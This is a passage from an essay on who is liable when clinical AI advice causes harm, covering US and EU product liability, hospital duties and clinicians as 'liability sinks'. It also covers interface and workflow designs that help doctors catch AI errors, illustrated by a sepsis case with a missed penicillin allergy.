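Under American product liability law, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. A product can be defective because of its design, a manufacturing fault, or inadequate instructions or warnings. The patient in the sepsis case could argue that the developer should have warned doctors that its program ignores scanned letters, or designed it to flag documents it hadn't processed.

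She would first have to persuade the court that the program is a product. Courts have hesitated to apply these rules to software because it isn't tangible and because a professional supposedly makes the decision. Mello and Guha describe a case outside medicine in which a court dismissed claims of defective design on the ground that algorithms aren't products. Other courts have been more receptive. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court allowed a claim that a drug-management program's confusing interface had led physicians to think they had scheduled a medicine when they hadn't.

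A patient must also identify what is wrong with the software, not just prove that it gave a bad answer, and most states require her to show that a reasonable, safer design was available. This is a serious obstacle when nobody can explain why a model reached its conclusion. The sepsis patient has an unusually good claim because the fault and its remedy are easy to describe. Her claim would be harder to make if the program had read the letter and recommended penicillin anyway, because she might never find out why.

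Federal law can also block a claim. When the FDA has given a device full premarket approval, its maker is largely protected from state lawsuits over its safety. Most AI devices don't have this protection because they reached the market by an easier route, based on their resemblance to an existing device. Developers of programs that the FDA doesn't regulate don't have it either, since their programs have no approval.

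### The new European rules

The European Union has removed some of these obstacles. Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985, which left it unclear whether software sold on its own was a product. The new directive covers software, including AI, however the developer supplies it. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so many programs that hospitals already use will stay under the old rules unless their makers change them substantially.

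An injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that the developer was careless. If she has a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once she shows that it is likely. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption.

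Another provision prevents a developer from using a contract to exclude its liability to the patient, so a licence like HeartWise's would not have the same effect. Under a further provision, that liability doesn't shrink because someone else contributed to the harm. The sepsis patient could recover the full amount from the developer even if the doctor should have asked about allergies, and the developer would then have to seek a contribution from the doctor or hospital.

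The developer would probably reply that the program was not defective because its instructions told doctors to check for allergies. The directive takes instructions into account, but it also considers reasonably foreseeable use. A developer can easily foresee that a busy doctor will sign an ordinary-looking order without checking, and the patient could argue that a safe program has to allow for this.

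A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence claims easier too. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in early 2025 that it would withdraw it. The directive would have let courts presume a link between someone's fault and an AI's output. However, its preamble excluded cases where an AI only gave advice and a human then assessed it and acted, because the harm could be traced to the human in the ordinary way. So the directive would probably not have helped the sepsis patient much. Her claim against the doctor or the hospital still depends on national law.

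### The hospital's share

A hospital can be liable for its own negligence, and as an employer it is usually liable when an employee is negligent at work. Many doctors at American hospitals are independent contractors, so the hospital may not be liable for their negligence, though it may still be if it presents them as its own staff.

The hospital's own duties are less settled. American law expects hospitals to check doctors' competence before letting them practise and at intervals afterwards. A patient's lawyer could argue that a hospital should do the same for an AI by asking about past errors, testing it on local patients and repeating the tests. A New Mexico court considered a similar duty for jaw implants in *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*. It refused to make the hospital strictly liable for a defective implant that the surgeon had chosen, but left open whether the hospital should have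 investigated the implant's safety. The court worried that such investigations might be expensive and duplicate the FDA's work. That worry applies less to programs that the FDA never reviews.

In the sepsis case, the strongest claim against the hospital would concern decisions it made that required no expertise in machine learning: how many patients the doctor had, what she learned about the program, and whether anyone checked which documents the program could read.

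Contracts determine who finally pays. Mello and Guha recommend that hospitals negotiate terms under which the developer pays for errors in the AI's output and the hospital pays for misuse or poor installation. They think hospitals are in a good position to insist on this because many developers are competing for their business. The hospital and the developer could still argue about the sepsis case under these terms, because the recommendation was wrong but the hospital also used the program without making sure that someone asked about allergies.

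Patients may blame the hospital when AI advice causes harm. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, participants held hospitals more responsible, and said they were more likely to sue, when an AI was involved than when a physician had acted alone. The effect was weaker when the physician had worked interactively with the AI.

### Are clinicians "liability sinks"?

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that the present arrangement concentrates liability on the wrong person, the clinician. They think clinicians will draw liability away from the people who built, bought or approved an AI, as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. The liability sink is the legal counterpart of Elish's moral crumple zone.

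Their explanation is that the clinician is the easiest person to sue. Proving that she fell below professional standards takes less evidence than proving a defect in an opaque program, and claimants in Britain can rely on her employer to pay. The product liability rules in England and Wales still follow the 1985 European directive and seem not to cover software supplied without hardware. A clinician who loses can seek a contribution from the developer, but she would face the same problems of proof as the patient, and the contract may rule out such a claim.

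Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, describe how a hospital could make this worse. In their example, a clinic installs a program that outperforms doctors at detecting sepsis or planning cancer treatment. The clinic makes its doctors "controllers" who only review the output, then gives them more patients because reviewing is quicker. The doctors end up approving everything. If something goes wrong, their share of the liability may be far larger than their share of the decision.

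The word "sink" exaggerates the clinician's financial burden, since the employer usually pays. But as Lawton and colleagues point out, the employer pays only because a court has found the clinician at fault. She may have to live with that finding, and clinicians involved in serious errors can suffer depression and anxiety afterwards.

#### Sharing the cost

Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal by Smith and Fotheringham for clinicians and developers to pay into a common insurance fund, with contributions based on risk. Patients could then receive compensation without first proving whose mistake it was. But a fund weakens the incentive to prevent errors unless careless developers and hospitals pay more. AJMC (2026) mentions aviation as another model because investigators there divide fault among pilots, systems and manufacturers.

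The law could also treat an AI as a member of the clinical team, so that whoever "employs" it is liable for its mistakes, just as an employer is for a human employee's. Courts would then have to decide how good its advice must be. A developer might argue that the standard of a reasonable clinician is too high for its program, but Lawton and colleagues note that few hospitals would want a program whose maker admits it is worse than their staff.

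#### The case for the professional

There are good arguments for leaving much of the liability with the doctor. She can obtain information that the AI lacks, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives her a reason to do so. Suppose one patient in 2,000 has a severe penicillin allergy that is missing from the allergy field. Asking all 2,000 about allergies, at ten seconds each, takes about five and a half hours, which is a small amount of time to spend preventing a reaction that could kill. A patient also benefits from having an obvious person to sue, instead of several companies that blame each other.

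In focus groups reported by Medical Economics (2025), 18 American and European surgeons generally agreed that they held final responsibility even when they used AI. Radiologists seem more divided. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for an AI's errors and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

The argument works only for errors that the doctor could have caught. Making her liable gives her a reason to ask about allergies, but it can't help her find a fault in how the program reads laboratory results, and it may discourage her from using the program. The developer can find that fault once and correct it for every hospital. It makes sense for each to be liable for what they could reasonably have prevented, which in the sepsis case would make both liable.

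Some developers have accepted liability voluntarily. Digital Diagnostics sells an AI that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. The company carries malpractice insurance for the system and takes responsibility for injuries the system causes. The system would have been difficult to sell without this commitment, because no doctor signs the result.

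## Which designs make the human's judgement count?

Making a doctor liable for an error protects patients only if she has a fair chance of catching it. Designers can improve that chance by changing when she sees the AI's recommendation, what the screen shows with it, and which cases reach her. Hospitals can also change her working conditions. Researchers have tested some of these changes, mostly in small experiments on recorded or simulated cases. Asking more of the human doesn't always improve decisions.

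### Deciding before seeing the advice

The simplest remedy is to make people record an answer before they see the recommendation, then let them revise it. This should reduce anchoring, and it gives the hospital the record of unaided judgement needed to find out whether review helps. But the veterinary radiologists who worked this way followed the AI less often both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the design could raise or lower accuracy.

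Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, tried it in four experiments on real past cases. In two of them, they also tested showing the advice together with the case:

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Advice shown with the case | Judgement first, then advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans (14 radiologists) | 76% | 80% | 84% | 77% |
| Electrocardiograms (44 medical staff and students) | 54% | 70% | 82% | 66% |
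| Spine X-rays (16 orthopaedists) | 79% | 78% | Not tested | 88% |
| Endoscopy videos (256 specialists and trainees) | 77% | 82% | Not tested | 80% |

People did worse in both comparisons, by 7 and 16 percentage points, when they made their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. The radiologists who worked this way gained almost nothing from the advice, although the AI was right slightly more often than they were. With the spine X-rays, however, the orthopaedists followed the same procedure and ended up about nine points better than either they or the AI had been alone.

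The MRI comparison is more reliable because the same radiologists worked both ways. In the electrocardiogram study, different people used each procedure and read only 20 recordings, so one group may have been more skilled. Still, these results make it hard to recommend, as a general rule, that the human judge first. Doing so also takes more effort. Cabitza and colleagues count two human judgements per case instead of one, although the second is often quick.

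### Making people stop and think

Judgement first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people so that they think about a case before accepting an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three of them with the usual practice of showing a recommendation and an explanation straight away. One made people decide before seeing the advice, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked.

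The forcing functions reduced overreliance, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was larger for people with a high "need for cognition", meaning they like effortful thinking. In a hospital, the designs may therefore be least helpful to the doctors who are most inclined to sign without thinking.

Zhang and colleagues point out another drawback: people get no help from the AI while they form their own view. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, add that people must still make sense of the AI's finished answer afterwards, when they are already anchored on their own. That could explain why the radiologists in the MRI study changed so little.

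A delay also gives nobody new information. If a hospital made a doctor wait 30 seconds before each of 100 orders, the doctor would lose 50 minutes and might spend them rereading the same two lines.

### Explanations that people can check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the AI's answer. If an AI draws a route through a maze, anyone can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A heatmap on a chest X-ray doesn't allow this kind of check, because the doctor still has to work out whether the patient has pneumonia.

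This fits the earlier experiments, in which heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from biased models. Citations seemed to help the physicians answering questions about skin disease, but only when they noticed that no passage supported the AI's wrong answer.

People may also want to know what information a model used, which is a simpler question than how it reasons. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 17 of 32 pilots wondered what the system took into account, such as whether its flight times included the approach to the runway. Only three asked why it had made a certain recommendation. A list of the information an AI used and left out is easier to produce and check than an account of its reasoning.

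### Evidence for and against several options

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a more radical change, which he called "evaluative AI". The system gives evidence for and against each possible answer but recommends none. The person has to choose the answer, so this is no longer under-the-loop support. QMR, the 1980s diagnostic program, did something similar by listing the findings that a physician's own diagnosis could and couldn't explain.

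Reading the evidence for three antibiotics takes longer than reading one order. Holmberg and colleagues also note that the AI gathers this evidence without the human's involvement. If the AI hasn't read a letter, the case for and against every drug will omit it. They describe another design, the "reflection machine", which offers no analysis and asks questions to make people examine their own reasoning. A good question could prompt a doctor to look for something that neither she nor the AI has considered.

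There is little evidence on how well such designs work in practice. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that researchers had mostly proposed alternatives to recommendations as concepts and seldom compared them with recommendations in experiments.

### Supporting pilots before the emergency

Zhang and colleagues made such a comparison with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. They gave the pilots one of four versions of a system for choosing an airport in an emergency. The baseline was a table of information about nearby airports. The second version added recommendations once the emergency began. The third marked possible problems at airports throughout the flight but gave no recommendations, and the fourth combined these continuous hints with recommendations.

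In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. The AI recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, which was filling up with other diverted flights. The AI had no data on traffic, and the experimenters had told the pilots that it used only the data in the table.

| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
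| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant, and the groups were very small. But the result suggests that telling people what an AI leaves out may not be enough to make them consider it. Two of the three pilots who ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options did consider the traffic.

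Removing the recommendation reduced the AI's influence but did not eliminate it, because the hints also influenced people. The system marked slightly wet runways at Berlin in red, and some pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe.

Continuous support didn't slow the pilots down. After an engine failure, pilots decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average with AI support than with the table alone, depending on which of the three AI versions they used. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with both hints and recommendations were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations only, though this result was less certain. Many pilots with both had already planned for an emergency and used the recommendation to confirm their plan, whereas those with recommendations only had to check the recommendation first. Continuous support does take attention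 during the ordinary part of the flight, and the preparation was less useful when the emergency was a kind the pilots had not expected.

Hospitals could support doctors in a similar way. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, point out that two patients can have identical readings at one moment while one is recovering and the other is deteriorating. An AI that makes a separate prediction from each set of readings will treat these patients alike, but a display of how each has changed would help a doctor tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues describe a proposed redesign of a sepsis tool that would suggest which laboratory tests would most reduce uncertainty about a patient. A doctor could use these suggestions while still deciding.

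### Choosing which cases need a person

A hospital could also save human review for the cases where it is most likely to help. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating medical AI, proposes accepting the AI's output when evaluators can predict it will succeed, rejecting it when they predict failure, and sending only borderline cases to a human.

The earlier example shows why this could work. The AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and the doctor corrects 30% of its errors but spoils 5% of its right answers. If she reviews every case, 885 decisions are right. If the 300 cases in which the AI is least certain contain 70 of its 100 errors, and she reviews only those, she corrects 21 errors and introduces about 12, so about 910 decisions are right. That is better than either the AI alone or the doctor reviewing every case, and she has 700 fewer cases to review.

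The example assumes that she is just as good at correcting the difficult cases, and that the AI is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. But Zhang and colleagues warn that models can be wrong with high confidence. An AI is particularly unlikely to flag an error caused by information it never received, so allocation should also depend on what information is missing. A record with an unread document could go to a doctor however confident the AI is.

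The Swedish mammography trial is the best evidence for varying how much human review a case gets according to its risk. A radiologist still looked at every woman's images, so the trial doesn't show that a hospital can safely leave some cases with no human review.

#### Two doctors who never see the AI's answer

Cabitza and colleagues also tested an arrangement they call displacement. A clinician decides without seeing the AI's answer. If the AI agrees, the decision stands. Otherwise, a second clinician decides without seeing either answer. Neither clinician can approve the AI's recommendation, because neither sees it.

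Displacement was the most accurate arrangement for the knee scans (87%), the spine X-rays (89%) and the endoscopy videos (85%), although its lead over judgement first for the X-rays could be due to chance. It did worse than the AI alone on the electrocardiograms (63% compared with 70%). These figures come from a simulation that combined clinicians' recorded first answers with the AI's, and no hospital team worked this way.

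With two possible answers, displacement amounts to a majority vote among two clinicians and the AI. If each clinician is right with probability *H*, the AI is right with probability *A*, and their errors are independent, then:

accuracy = *HA* + (1 − *H*)*AH* + *H*(1 − *A*)*H*

The three terms cover the cases where the first clinician and the AI are both right, where the second clinician sides with a correct AI, and where the second clinician sides with a correct colleague. Two doctors who are each right 85% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time would together reach about 95%. If the AI were right 98% of the time, the vote would reach only 97%, slightly worse than the AI alone. The vote also fails when the clinicians are little better than chance, as with the electrocardiograms.

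Displacement needs fewer human judgements than judgement first. The radiologists agreed with the AI on 68% of the knee scans, so 100 scans would take about 132 human judgements instead of 200. But a second doctor has to be available, which could be difficult in an emergency department at night. Two doctors who read the same incomplete chart are also likely to make the same mistake, which makes the vote less useful than the formula implies.

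### What the hospital has to provide

None of these designs will help a doctor who has no time to use them. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a 2026 commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, which sets out four conditions for effective oversight. Clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and the practical ability to intervene.

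The sepsis doctor lacked the first two. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that clinicians should be able to inspect the underlying clinical information and keep working safely when the system is unavailable. The need to work without the system gives a hospital a reason to prevent deskilling.

Giving the human enough time to check is the expensive condition. If a doctor signs 30 recommendations in a shift and each needs a two-minute check, the hospital has to give her an hour, and it can't count that hour as time saved by the AI.

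Authority to override the AI also means little if using it is unpleasant. In Toro-Tobon and colleagues' thyroid example, overriding the AI meant extra work. A hospital could reduce this imbalance by asking doctors for reasons in a random sample of all cases, including those where they agreed with the AI. It could also promise not to punish staff for good-faith overrides, and refuse to set targets for agreement like those STAT reported at naviHealth. These protections address the fears that kept Polish clerks from overruling the computer, but we don't know how much they would change decisions.

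### Testing whether the review works

A hospital can insert known mistakes among the AI's real recommendations to measure how well its doctors catch errors. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on AI safety in healthcare, recommends testing how staff respond when the AI's advice is incorrect and when it is selectively withheld, which shows what they decide unaided.

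If a doctor signs a seeded false order, the software must cancel it and tell her it was a test before anyone can act on it. The hospital also needs enough tests for a reasonably precise estimate of how often doctors catch errors. If they catch 8 of 20 seeded errors, their true detection rate could be between about 19% and 64%. Catching 40 of 100 would narrow that range to about 30% to 50%. Running 100 tests is practical for a department over several months, but not for judging one doctor.

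The tests can also make review look better than it is. If an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, adding 20 seeded errors doubles the error rate, and people may pay more attention when errors are common. Seeded errors on a screen can't show whether a doctor would have asked the patient a question, because the patient is invented and can't be questioned.

Audits of real decisions cover some of this. The study of allergy and kidney alerts showed that counting overrides is not enough. An auditor has to judge samples of both the overrides and the accepted recommendations, since the accepted ones include the AI's errors that people approved. This takes experts' time, and the auditors should see the patient's full file without the AI's recommendation.

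### Giving up approval case by case

Some critics think no redesign will make individual approval reliable enough. The law professor Nicholson Price argues that current oversight relies too heavily on clinicians to review every recommendation, as reported in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) calls such review symbolic reassurance, partly because clinicians' working conditions prevent them from seriously questioning an AI's output.

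One alternative is to automate openly. The AI would act by itself on a defined set of cases, and the hospital would test it beforehand, audit samples, and suspend it if errors rose. Nobody could then pretend that a doctor had considered each case, and doctors could spend their time with patients. When the AI is much more accurate than its reviewers, removing the approval step could reduce errors.

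But automation also removes the person who might know something the AI doesn't, and an audit finds a dangerous decision only after someone has acted on it. An oversight committee could approve a monthly report as carelessly as a doctor might sign an order. Patients may also not accept the change. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients thought an endoscopist needed to oversee the AI.

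The objections are weaker when mistakes are minor and reversible. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, another review, suggests that administrative tasks might only need auditing afterwards, but decisions about diagnosis and treatment need stronger controls beforehand. By that standard, a hospital could automate appointment reminders long before it automated intravenous antibiotics.

The other alternative is not to use the AI. Green proposes that agencies prove their oversight works before using an AI, which would rule out many systems. This seems right where the AI is no better than the staff and the staff can't catch its errors. The main objection is that people working without AI also make mistakes, as the surgeons in the Leeds trial did. A clinic with nobody to read its X-rays may have no better option than an AI. A ban could also lead doctors to consult chatbots on their own phones,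 where the hospital can't check anything.

### Would any of this have caught the allergy?

Asking the doctor to record her own judgement first might not have saved the sepsis patient. Working from the chart, she would have written "sepsis", which was correct, and might well have chosen the same drug. Recording her judgement would have helped only if she had gone back to taking a history before deciding. A delay before signing would have helped even less, and so would a confidence score, because nothing in the AI's data gave grounds for a low one.

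Displacement could fail when the first doctor knows something that isn't in the chart. Suppose the first doctor asks about allergies, learns that the patient is allergic to penicillin, and chooses another drug. The AI disagrees, so the case goes to a second doctor, who works from the chart and prefers penicillin. In the version that Cabitza and colleagues simulated, the two doctors don't communicate, so the second would overrule the first without knowing about the allergy. To prevent this, a hospital would have to let the first doctor pass on what the patient said.

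A screen that showed the gaps in the record, as the FDA recommends, would have had a better chance. The pilots' experience suggests that a general warning about the AI's limits can fail, but this message would be about one patient and give the doctor a next step. A program that supported the whole visit could have shown the same gap to the nurse when the patient arrived, while there was plenty of time to ask.

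The most dependable change would be to require an answer about allergies before anyone could order an antibiotic, as MYCIN did in the 1970s. The software should not treat an empty field as "no", and it should offer "unable to ask" for patients who are too ill to reply. This would take only ten seconds per patient. A hurried doctor could still click "no allergies" without asking, so the nurse should ask again before giving the drug.

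The patient could help too. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, argues that patients' ability to question an AI's recommendation can be a safety mechanism, although they may be unable to do so in an emergency or when confused. If the doctor had said, "We're going to give you a type of penicillin," a patient who was awake would probably have objected.
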